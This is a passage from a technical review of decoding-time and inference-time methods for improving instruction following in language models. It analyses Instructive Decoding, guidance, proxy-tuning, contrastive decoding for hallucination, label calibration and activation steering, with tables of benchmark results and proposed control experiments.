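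The average also hides large gains and losses in individual task categories. Three of the twelve categories improved for all four models: cause and effect, textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and writing titles. For Tk-XL, five categories got worse under the opposite instruction, including keyword tagging, which fell from 58.08 to 55.09, and question rewriting, which fell from 54.01 to 51.51. Only two got worse for OpenSNI-7B, but by much more. Coreference resolution (working out what a word refers to) fell from 51.83 to 42.51, and word analogies, where Tk-XL gained almost six points, fell from 43.33 to 34.56.

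Some failures follow a pattern. One task asks the model to fill in a blank with one of two objects in a question. Its instruction gives "trophy" and "suitcase" as an example pair. For a question about diet and exercise, the correct answer was "exercise". OpenSNI-7B normally answered "diet", but with Instructive Decoding it answered "trophy".

The contrast probably encourages this error. Both runs contain the input, but only one contains the real instruction, so subtraction lowers the scores of words suggested by the input relative to those of words in the instruction. Kim and colleagues observe that wrong answers under their method often borrow from the instruction, and that the method mainly hurts tasks whose answers must use exact words from the input.

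On word analogies, some of the loss may come from the reference answers. For the tool used to spread something, the method produced "spatula", a reasonable answer that scores zero because the reference was "knife".

The exact value of ε doesn't seem critical. Kim and colleagues tested the null version with 101 values from −0.5 to 0.5. Scores were stable between 0.1 and 0.4 and fell above 0.4. Negative values, which add the distorted run's scores instead of subtracting them, lowered performance. Because the result holds over such a wide range, it is unlikely to come from tuning ε on the test set.

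### How much of the gap between datasets closes

Kim and colleagues also tested models on datasets other than the one they learned from:

| Model | Test dataset | Normal | Null | Random words | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Super-NaturalInstructions | 23.61 | 31.21 | 30.93 | 31.38 |
| T0-3B | Super-NaturalInstructions | 26.58 | 29.33 | 29.49 | 29.46 |
| Tk-Large | Unnatural Instructions | 43.25 | 44.57 | 44.44 | 43.42 |

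They conclude that the method "effectively addresses the shift between training and test distributions". Alpaca's gain of 7.77 points, by far the largest in the paper, does occur under such a shift, but measuring how much of the shift the method addresses requires a reference model.

OpenSNI-7B is a good reference for Alpaca because both started as LLaMA 7B, and OpenSNI learned from the dataset used in the test. With normal decoding, the matched gap between them is 48.05 − 23.61 = 24.44 points. Tk-XL can serve the same purpose for T0-3B, since both are 3-billion-parameter models that started from the same version of T5. Using the opposite instruction throughout gives the following results:

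| Model and reference | Original gap | Gap if only the shifted model uses the method | Gap if both use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B and OpenSNI-7B | 24.44 | 16.67 (32% smaller) | 18.09 (26% smaller) |
| T0-3B and Tk-XL | 18.78 | 15.90 (15% smaller) | 17.23 (8% smaller) |

The last column is the fairer test of the claim. By that measure, about three quarters of Alpaca's gap and more than nine tenths of T0's remain.

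Tk-Large has no comparable reference on Unnatural Instructions. It gained more from the null instruction there than on Super-NaturalInstructions (1.32 points against 0.69), but much less from the opposite instruction (0.17 against 1.11). If the method specifically countered distribution shift, both versions should have helped more on the unfamiliar dataset. The opposite instruction's small gain is also a reason to doubt the main experiment's suggestion that it is the best choice in general.

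A further test used MMLU, a collection of exam questions unlike any of these models' tuning data. Subtracting the scores of the opposite instruction raised exact match from 32.16 to 33.79 for Tk-Large, from 43.53 to 46.85 for Tk-XL and from 42.22 to 43.17 for OpenSNI-7B. These gains of one to three points are closer to the gains on held-out tasks than to Alpaca's. So the method appears to give a small general improvement, plus an extra gain for Alpaca that needs a separate explanation.

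### Two worked examples do more

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Alpaca's score to 37.06 with normal decoding. Kim and colleagues don't name the test set beside this result, but it is probably Super-NaturalInstructions, the only dataset for which they describe prompts with two examples. Tk-XL's score in the same comparison, 54.34, also matches the 54.3 that Wang, Mishra and colleagues measured on that dataset.

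The two correct examples therefore raised Alpaca's score by 13.45 points, compared with 7.77 points for Instructive Decoding. When someone can supply such examples, this simple change to the prompt outperforms the decoding method. The gain equals 55% of Alpaca's gap to OpenSNI-7B, but OpenSNI-7B's score with examples is unknown, so we can't tell how much the gap would shrink if both models got them.

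Using both helped a little more. With the null instruction, ε = 0.2 and examples in the prompt, Alpaca scored 38.75, a further gain of 1.69 points. Tk-XL's gain shrank to less than half a point. Kim and colleagues suggest that the examples had already provided much of the improvement.

A fixed prompt takes even less work because nobody has to write examples for each task. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues placed the same text before every input, whatever the task, and reported improvements of 34.58% for base models and 12.26% for instruction-tuned ones. A comparison with Instructive Decoding on the same models would be useful, since a fixed prefix needs only one run.

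### Could shorter answers explain Alpaca's gain?

Alpaca learned from conversational responses, but many test tasks expect only a label, so Rouge-L's penalty on extra words may lower Alpaca's score. If the reference answer is "True", the reply "True" scores 100, while "The answer is probably true" scores 33.

If about 12% of Alpaca's replies changed from correct five-word sentences to correct single words, its average score would rise by nearly eight points. That would account for the entire gain with no additional correct answers.

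The subtraction could plausibly have this effect because Alpaca would be likely to start a full sentence without an instruction that asks for a label. The distorted run would then give high scores to typical opening words, and subtracting those scores would help the bare label come first. This would be a real improvement in following the requested format, but it wouldn't show that Alpaca had become better at the tasks themselves.

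Kim and colleagues compared response lengths with and without their method for Tk-XL, Tk-XXL and OpenSNI-7B, but not for Alpaca. They report label coherence, which counts an answer as correct even if it is worded differently, only for the Tk-Instruct models. Reporting both measures for Alpaca would show how many of the 7.77 points come from format.

Output format can affect scores by several points. Kung and Peng raised the overall score of the 11-billion-parameter T0 by 8.4 points by restricting it to permitted labels, whereas Instructive Decoding raised the score of the smaller T0-3B by only about 3.

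### The cost of a second run

Instructive Decoding runs the model twice for every token and keeps two sets of intermediate results in memory. The extra computation could instead be used to run a larger model. Tk-XL (3 billion parameters) with the method scored 46.69, slightly above Tk-XXL (11 billion) without it (46.01), even though two runs of Tk-XL take less computation than one run of Tk-XXL. But Tk-XXL was easy to beat on this test, because without the method it scored only 0.65 points higher than Tk-XL. Tk-Large with the method (42.21) remained well behind Tk-XL without it (45.36).

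One way to save computation is to run the contrast only where it might matter. The method in *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) intervenes only at tokens where the model is highly uncertain, which fits the finding that Instructive Decoding rarely changes confident choices. In their survey of decoding methods, Wang and colleagues describe another approach, speculative contrastive decoding, which uses a smaller model's predictions to speed up generation.

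The subtracted scores can also come from a smaller model. Kim and colleagues gave the opposite instruction to a smaller Tk-Instruct model and subtracted its logits from those of a larger one. They compared this with standard contrastive decoding, in which the smaller model gets the real instruction. Standard contrastive decoding did slightly better when the smaller model was tiny, but its advantage disappeared as that model's size increased. Using the opposite instruction made the results less sensitive to the smaller model's size.

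### Guidance on older and newer models

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied guidance to text in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. In their basic version, the second run omits almost the whole prompt, including any question, rather than just the instruction. They write the strength as γ = 1 + α. Their standard setting of γ = 1.5 corresponds to ε = 0.33 under greedy decoding.

The results were mixed, as with Instructive Decoding. At γ = 1.5, untuned LLaMA 7B improved from 73.6 to 81.3 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. It fell from 56.0 to 52.7 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and from 73.1 to 71.8 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Sanchez and colleagues also compared guidance to doubling the model's size. They found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, and each approach did better on two of the other four.

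They had expected guidance to affect a model's word choices in much the same way as instruction tuning, but the most probable tokens under each overlapped little. Guidance gives the prompt more weight, which evidently differs from teaching a model how to respond to it.

There appears to be no published test of Instructive Decoding itself on models from 2025 or 2026. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a test of guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. The test moved IFEval's constraints into the system prompt, where developers put instructions for a whole conversation, and left the task in the user's message. The second run omitted the system prompt, much like the null version of Instructive Decoding, and a filter excluded implausible tokens.

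The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint. The last column is for the same model after Mu and colleagues trained it further on data that included system prompts and constraints.

| γ | Equivalent ε | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 0 | 66.6 | 84.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 75.3 | 83.6 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| 1.6 | 0.38 | 74.7 | 84.9 |

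The gain of almost nine points is much larger than the one or two that Instructive Decoding usually achieves, and it was measured by a program whose scoring doesn't generally favor short replies. The original model's best score was 77.2, at γ = 1.9. On a separate rule-following test, guidance made little difference.

But two simpler alternatives did at least as well. When Mu and colleagues put the constraints at the start of the user's message, the original model scored 77.9 without guidance. The model had apparently learned to follow such constraints mainly in user messages. Guidance recovered most of the loss from the unfamiliar position, while moving the text recovered all of it without extra computation.

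The other alternative was further training, which raised the score by 17.4 points. Adding guidance to the further-trained model raised it by about one more point, well within the margin of error of roughly ±3 points. This suggests that guidance mostly strengthens the model's existing response to instructions when that response is too weak, and that it helps less after good training.

### What the second run should leave out

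Recent variants control more carefully what differs between the two runs. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) studied models that repeat a memorised fact when a passage in the prompt contradicts it. Earlier methods removed the passage, which also changed the instruction referring to it. Lee and colleagues contrasted the full prompt with two altered versions, one with a different instruction and one with a different passage, and gave each contrast its own strength. Across six models, this gained 7.2 points over ordinary sampling on passages that contradict known facts.

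In models that process images as well as text, both runs may use the same instruction and differ only in the image. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) reports that subtraction can then make a model less likely to follow an instruction to abstain when the image doesn't support an answer. This happens if the second run responds to the instruction more strongly than the first. The proposed solution separates the instruction's effect from the contrast between images, but it needs three runs.

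Kim and colleagues found something similar when they put the opposite instruction in front of the real one instead of replacing it. Tk-Large scored 31.83 on MMLU, slightly below its normal 32.16. Because both runs included the real instruction, the subtraction probably removed part of that instruction's effect, which it was supposed to strengthen.

Instruction Contrastive Decoding, a method for images and text, distorts the instruction by adding a misleading prefix or role description. According to *CONCOR* (2026), it chooses only among tokens that are probable under the original instruction, a safeguard that Instructive Decoding lacks.

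### Adding the effect of training

Proxy-tuning uses the difference between two small models to adjust a large one. One small model is instruction-tuned and the other is its untuned version. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) gives the formula

s = s_large + (s_small tuned − s_small untuned)

where each s is a set of logits. Suppose the large model gives two tokens the logits 2.0 and 1.0, the tuned small model gives them 0.5 and 1.5, and the untuned one gives them 1.0 and 0.5. Tuning lowered the first token by 0.5 and raised the second by 1.0, so the large model's logits become 1.5 and 2.0 and its choice changes.

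The method needs no access to the large model's weights, but its basic form requires all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) tried a version that works with bytes instead of tokens. It applied the difference between two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one of them tuned, to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

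Proxy-tuning adds information from training, which a distorted instruction can't do. But the adjustment reflects the tasks the small model was trained on, so it may be less reliable on other kinds of task.

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a related method to produce training data. It contrasts a tuned model with its pretrained version to generate responses, then trains other models on them. Only generating the data takes extra computation, so the trained models run at normal speed.

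### Three rules that ignore the instruction

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, changed a model's output scores without any second run of a neural network. They wrote three rules by hand for Llama 2 7B, a base model that had no instruction tuning:

1. Raise the score for ending the response steadily as it gets longer.
2. Raise or lower the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts at every step. For example, make "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model tended to use them to start mistaken refusals.
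3. Lower the score of every token that has already appeared in the response.

They adjusted the rules on separate validation prompts, then had a judge model compare the responses with those of an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, correcting for response length. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons on its own and 24.4% with the rules, where 50% would mean equal quality. Leaving out any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the first, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third.

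None of the rules depends on what the instruction says. They work because the base model already connects instructions with suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of an instruction's own response with that of a good response to another instruction. The instruction's own response was more probable 80.4% of the time under the base model and 77.4% of the time under the instruction-tuned model.

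This makes it harder to interpret the gains that Instructive Decoding attributes to closer attention to the instruction. A change in output scores can make a model follow instructions better just by suppressing bad openings, repetition or overlong replies. Hewitt and colleagues worked with base models, which have more of these faults than tuned ones, so their large gain may not carry over to a model like Alpaca. But if Alpaca's main problem on Super-NaturalInstructions was wordiness, a rule that ends replies sooner might recover some of Instructive Decoding's gains with half the computation.

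## Whether the contrast itself produces the gains

A contrastive method can raise a score without working as its designers intended. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 checked for this by comparing decoding-time methods with simple controls, such as always favouring "Yes" or adding random noise. The studies looked at false answers, not unfamiliar tasks, so they don't show how well any method works under a distribution shift. But many of the methods they tested use the same kind of subtraction as Instructive Decoding, and some of the same alternative explanations apply to Instructive Decoding.

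### A general push towards "Yes"

Models that process images and text sometimes describe objects that aren't in the image, an error called object hallucination. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) is meant to prevent this by running the model a second time on a noisy copy of the image. The noisy run should rely more on guesses based on what such scenes usually contain, so subtracting its logits from the original run's should suppress those guesses.

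Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested this using LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding on POPE, a set of questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "Yes" for half of the questions, so the last two columns of the table can be calculated from the two before them.

| Images and absent objects | Decoding | Accuracy (%) | Answers "Yes" (%) | "Yes" when present (%) | "Yes" when absent (%) |
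|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Normal | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random objects | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA, misleading objects | Normal | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, misleading objects | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

VCD made the model answer "Yes" more often on both sets. Accuracy rose on COCO, where the model had answered "No" too often, and fell on GQA, where it hadn't. On both sets, the model more often answered "Yes" about absent objects, which is the error VCD is meant to prevent.

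To see why, let m be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" in the normal run, and m̃ the same margin in the noisy run. VCD answers according to

m + α(m − m̃)

with α usually 1. The noisy image hides objects, so the noisy run leans towards "No". On its own, it answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions. Suppose m is −0.5, a narrow "No", and m̃ is −2.5. The new margin is −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5, and the answer becomes "Yes" whether or not the object is there.

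Yin and colleagues then tried two controls unrelated to hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other forced a "Yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities. The controls scored 87.6 and 89.6 on the COCO questions, compared with 88.6 for VCD. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, both controls beat VCD.

VCD also did worse than normal greedy decoding on four other benchmarks. In one captioning test, for example, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

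### How the plausibility constraint imitates greedy decoding

Many contrastive methods include the filter that Li and colleagues introduced with contrastive decoding, now usually called the adaptive plausibility constraint. It keeps a token w only if

p(w) ≥ β · max p(w′)

where the maximum is over all tokens w′, the probabilities come from the normal run, and β is often 0.1. Every other token gets a probability of zero. The constraint stops the subtraction from promoting absurd tokens, but it also changes ordinary sampling.

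In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model is asked about a phone that isn't in the image, and it gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling would therefore give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The cutoff here is 9.12%, so "Yes" is removed and the model always answers "No". When the model is less certain, say 80% against 20%, both answers remain and sampling continues as before. The constraint therefore acts like greedy decoding when the model is confident.

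Many reports compare contrastive decoding with plain sampling, which can make the contrast seem more helpful than it is. On the COCO questions with random objects, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 83.6 with plain sampling, 85.4 with sampling under the constraint alone, 87.1 with greedy decoding and 87.8 with VCD. VCD scored 4.2 points higher than plain sampling, but greedy decoding scored 3.5 points higher with a single run.

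Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains under sampling. That is too strong for these COCO questions, where the constraint alone produces less than half of VCD's gain and the push towards "Yes" may produce much of the rest. The conclusion fits the GQA questions better, because the constraint alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points there (about 2.5 according to the paper's text), close to the gain from most of the contrastive methods.

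### Does the correction depend on the error?

A method that corrects hallucinations should treat false answers differently from true ones. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured whether contrastive decoding does this. They ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and selected its "Yes" answers, of which about 3,450 were correct and about 260 were hallucinations.

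For each answer, they calculated the push, m − m̃, that a contrastive method adds to the margin. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that the method pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated "Yes" further towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct "Yes". A perfectly selective method would score 1, and a push unrelated to hallucination would score 0.5.

| Method | Second run | AUC | Average push on false "Yes" | Average push on correct "Yes" |
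|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Noisy image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | Misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) | Only the least useful parts of the image | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further in the wrong direction. Its AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55, which includes 0.5, the level expected by chance. The intervals for the other two methods exclude 0.5, so the paper's general claim that the correction is unrelated to hallucination holds only for VCD. But the misleading instruction moved the margin by only −0.17, towards "No", which would rarely change an answer because the model's typical margin was about 3.2.

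An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too crude to detect selectivity. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial push that was selective by design, using a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to estimate whether the object was present. The same test gave this push an AUC of about 0.89. They then mixed small amounts of the artificial push into VCD's own and found that the test could detect as little as 0.15 units. VCD's average push is 24 times that size, so the test would have detected even a small selective part.

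They also replaced each method's push with a constant, which contains no information about any image, and added it to the margin of every question.

| Method | Accuracy with the method (%) | With its average push as a constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04 | 86.48 |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 85.04 | 84.93 |
| SID | 85.89 | 86.43 |

Greedy decoding scored about 85.5%. For VCD and SID, the constant derived from each method scored higher than the method itself, so the variation from question to question was lowering the score. The best constant, +0.84, reached 86.86%. Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they used to score it, but tuning one number on 9,000 questions is unlikely to overfit much.

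Captions have no single yes-or-no margin, so the caption test replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average and spread and kept the plausibility constraint. The table shows the share of 500 captions that mentioned an absent object, so lower is better.

| Decoding | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 |
| VCD | 57.2 |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4 |
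| SID | 51.8 |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 |

The noise did at least as well as the real contrast. This isn't evidence that noise improves captions, because the noise matched to VCD had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, too little to change most choices. That run was probably close to sampling with the constraint alone. Greedy decoding is a more useful comparison, and it did better than everything else in the table.

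*CONCOR* reports better results for some contrastive methods. It asks a model to pick the object in an image from five options, and measures whether the contrast raises the correct option's score relative to the average wrong one. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B, VCD did so on only 41.6% of questions, Instruction Contrastive Decoding on 93.6%, and AvisC, which builds its second run from selected parts of the image, on 98.3%. On POPE, AvisC raised correct "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. A constant push towards "Yes" or "No" can't explain this, because it would move both rates in the same direction.

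However, the results vary by model. Instruction Contrastive Decoding raised accuracy on the five-option questions from 71.1% to 77.5% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B but lowered it from 21.8% to 12.8% for InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B. These figures come from sampled answers, so some of the gains may reflect more decisive choices rather than better ones. Still, they show that VCD's failure does not extend to every contrastive method.

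### Fifteen methods on instruction-tuned models

Some decoding-time methods made early LLaMA models much more truthful. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested whether such methods still help models that are more truthful to begin with. The main test was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions. An answer succeeded if a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, marked it both truthful and informative. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 61.1% of the questions.

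The study covers 15 methods, five models and three benchmarks, though not every combination. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each compared with greedy decoding on the same questions:

| Method | Questions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 817 | +1.0 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.5 | 100 | +2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | −2.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | −1.0 |
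| TRACE-LD | 817 | −2.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | +3.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 200 | +12.0 |

DoLa subtracts scores computed from one of the model's earlier layers. TRACE-LD is a small trained network, called an adapter, that adjusts the logits. In self-critique, the model revises its first answer, and in chain-of-thought, it reasons step by step before answering.

None of the methods that edit logits beat lowering the temperature, but most of these comparisons are too small to be conclusive. On the first 100 questions, TRACE-LD's difference from greedy decoding had a confidence interval from −13 to +5 points, so a two-point loss on 100 questions doesn't rule out a small benefit from contrastive decoding. Even on all 817 questions, the interval still included zero, running from −4.9 to +1.1. The clearest loss was on HaluEval, a test of factual answers, where TRACE-LD scored 5.8 points below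 greedy decoding on 500 questions.

A stronger contrast mostly made the model more cautious. As Sun raised the contrast weight from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while the share of truthful answers stayed between 84% and 93% without a clear trend. Sun tested most of these weights on only 50 questions each.

An earlier version of TRACE-LD had gained 7.5 points, but its training data overlapped with 27.2% of the test questions. The version that lost 2.0 points was trained on a separate dataset. Sun doesn't attribute the 9.5-point difference to overlap alone, because the two runs also generated their answers differently, and because overlapping data did slightly worse than separate data (−1.5 points against +1.5) in a separate experiment with a simpler adapter on 200 questions. Anyone testing a trained adapter, or the small tuned model in proxy-tuning, on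 supposedly unfamiliar tasks should still check for this overlap.

### Reasoning, self-critique and the choice of judge

Chain-of-thought had the largest gains in Sun's study. Longer answers don't explain them, because a version limited to 64 tokens gained 14 points with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. A prompt that cast the model as a fact-checker gained 19.1 points across all 817 TruthfulQA questions, but it told the model to consider common beliefs, which the benchmark tests. Chain-of-thought also added 5.6 points on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It didn't help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA with it and 76.1% without it in the study's logs.

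The self-critique gain depended on the judge. Sun gave the same answers and revisions to two more models:

| Judge | First answers (%) | Revised answers (%) | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

The judges disagreed mainly about revisions that were longer than the first answer. On these 408 revisions, Llama found a gain of 7.1 points and GPT-6 Astra a loss of 7.4. No judge found a clear difference on the 382 shorter ones. Sun suggests, only as a hypothesis, that long answers make more claims and so give a strict judge more chances to find a false one. The revisions also had an advantage in the comparison because they could use 256 tokens, while first answers could use only 128. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped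 in the middle of a sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions.

Without human ratings, the study can't show which judge is right. Sun couldn't recover the text of the chain-of-thought answers for the other judges to score, so only Llama judged them. Sun also warns that the DoLa code is a reimplementation and that failing to find a gain doesn't prove there is none. The suggestion that instruction tuning already captures most of what logit edits can achieve remains untested.

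### A large gain for one audio model

Contrastive decoding can also produce large gains over greedy decoding. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, tested four contrastive methods on three models that answer questions about sound. In the two best methods, the second run gets either no audio or noisy audio. The table shows changes in accuracy relative to greedy decoding on three benchmarks:

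| Model | Second run | SAKURA | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | No audio | +13.1 | +3.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Noisy audio | +8.0 | +2.6 | +8.0 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | No audio | +1.1 | −2.9 | −1.9 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Noisy audio | +3.1 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | No audio | +2.6 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Noisy audio | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.8 |

Each method used the same settings for every model, so the large gains for Qwen2.5-Omni don't come from tuning. The models make different kinds of mistakes. In about two thirds of its errors, Qwen2.5-Omni denied hearing any audio, guessed openly or refused to answer. Contrastive decoding corrected 41% of the denials and 34% of the guesses and refusals, but only about 20% of the confident wrong answers. Almost all of the other two models' errors were confident wrong answers.

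Much of the difference comes from the first word of the reply. When given no audio, Qwen2.5-Omni tends to begin with "Hmm" or "Sorry", and the subtraction makes those openings less likely. Among replies that originally denied hearing audio, 56% became correct when the subtraction changed the first token, compared with 10.5% when it did not.

This helps the user, but it may not require a second run. A fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry" might achieve much of the improvement, as hand-written rules did for Llama 2. The questions are also multiple-choice, so replacing a refusal with any answer would gain some points. The results for Instructive Decoding were similar, in that Alpaca gained far more than the other models, possibly because its wordy openings became less likely.

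### Which explanations could apply to Instructive Decoding

The sampling explanation doesn't apply to Instructive Decoding, because Kim and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main tests, without a plausibility constraint.

The finding that VCD does not address hallucination also doesn't apply directly to Instructive Decoding. According to Bendre and colleagues, VCD fails partly because the model can still detect many objects in the noisy image, so the useful information is in both runs and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Instructive Decoding, the second run usually lacks the real instruction, so the effect of that instruction can remain after the subtraction.

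The gains could still come from a shift in the balance of labels. Answers to binary tasks became more balanced in Kim and colleagues' plot, which may reflect either better understanding of the instructions or a constant push against the label the model favours.

Models often favour particular labels on Super-NaturalInstructions. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 of the benchmark's tasks. For each task, they divided the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across labels by its overall accuracy. The Llama 2 models averaged 0.6 or more with no more than two worked examples in the prompt. A model that gets 96% of the "True" cases right and 24% of the "False" ones would score 0.6.

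Label balance can't explain all the gains, because only 58 of the 119 test tasks in Kim and colleagues' main experiment are classification tasks with fixed labels. Title writing has no labels to balance, but the opposite instruction still raised scores on it by 0.5 to 1.7 points for all four models.

### Three controls that would decide

The most informative control would be a constant correction for each label. A known method of this kind is contextual calibration, from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. It works as follows:

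1. Keep the prompt but replace the input with something empty of content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label. In one example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% "Positive" and 38.2% "Negative".
3. For each real input, divide each label's probability by the recorded one and choose the label with the highest result.

A review that GPT-3 rates 58% "Positive" then scores 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". The threshold for "Positive" moves from 50% to 61.8% for every input.

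Written with logarithms, contextual calibration looks a lot like Instructive Decoding:

Contextual calibration: log p(label | I, x) − log p(label | I, "N/A")
Instructive Decoding: log p(label | I, x) − ε · log p(label | Ĩ, x)

Here I is the real instruction, Ĩ is the distorted one, and x is the input. Calibration removes the input from the second run, while Instructive Decoding removes or distorts the instruction. If the second run scored the same label higher by the same amount for every input in a task, Instructive Decoding would apply a constant correction, as calibration does.

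Contextual calibration would be a weak control, though, because Reif and Schwartz found that it helped little and could make instruction-tuned models worse. The "N/A" it uses as a neutral input isn't always neutral, as *Batch Calibration* (2023) explains. If a task asks whether a sentence answers a question and both are "N/A", the model may say they match because they are identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the task's own inputs. This worked better in Reif and Schwartz's tests, mainly with few or no worked examples. Training a small adapter on 16 labelled examples improved accuracy far more than either correction.

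The constant test in Bendre and colleagues' study avoids the need for a neutral input. For each task, researchers would run Instructive Decoding on unlabelled inputs, average the amount it subtracts from each label's score, and then subtract that average for every input. If the results match those of the full method, the method's gains on classification tasks come from label balance. If the full method does better, the differences between inputs contribute to the gains.

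Instructive Decoding changes about 7% of tokens in OpenSNI-7B's output, mostly where the model is unsure. To test whether disturbing these close decisions is enough by itself, researchers could add random noise with an average of zero, strong enough to change the same share of tokens. If the noise improved performance as much, the distorted instruction would be irrelevant. There is some evidence against this. Kim and colleagues found that the distorted instructions that hurt performance most when used alone helped most when subtracted. But the differences are small, and for their 3-billion-parameter model a single random word (46.46) did nearly as well as the opposite instruction (46.69).

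The last control is a second dataset that is not used to choose the strength, the distorted instruction or the prompt template. It should include tasks without labels, as well as classification tasks on which the model's answers are already balanced, since a method that only rebalances labels should not improve results there. A reference model trained on matching data should get the same treatment. Kim and colleagues tested on a separate dataset, Unnatural Instructions, but without such a reference model.

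## Changing activations or weights at inference time

Contrastive methods adjust a model's scores after it has computed them. Two other kinds of inference-time method change how the model computes those scores. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it generates text, and test-time training temporarily changes its weights.

### How steering for an instruction works

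At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. If an instruction such as "answer in lowercase" changes these numbers consistently, researchers can record the change and add it later, even when the instruction isn't in the prompt.

Earlier researchers had mostly steered for broad qualities such as honesty or tone. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, tried it on constraints from IFEval, as follows:

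1. Write many pairs of prompts that ask the same question, one with the instruction and one without. For constraints on format, there were about 450 examples per instruction, some of them reserved for choosing the layer.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations at the last token of each, h⁺ with the instruction and h without it.
3. Average the differences over the N pairs and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
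4. When the model answers a new question, add u, multiplied by a strength c, to the activations of every token at one layer.

In symbols,

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ),  u = v / ‖v‖
h_new = h + c · u

For constraints on format, the strength depends on the current activations:

c = z̄ − h · u

where z̄ is the average of h⁺ · u over the prompts with the instruction. Suppose z̄ is 5 and the current activations have h · u = 2.2. Then c is 2.8, which raises the component along u to exactly 5, the level typical of prompts that contain the instruction. If the instruction is already in the prompt and h · u is 4.6, c is only 0.4.

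When controlling response length, Stolfo and colleagues set the vector's strength by hand. With a vector for brevity, the same request for a movie plot produced 324 words at strength 0, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40.

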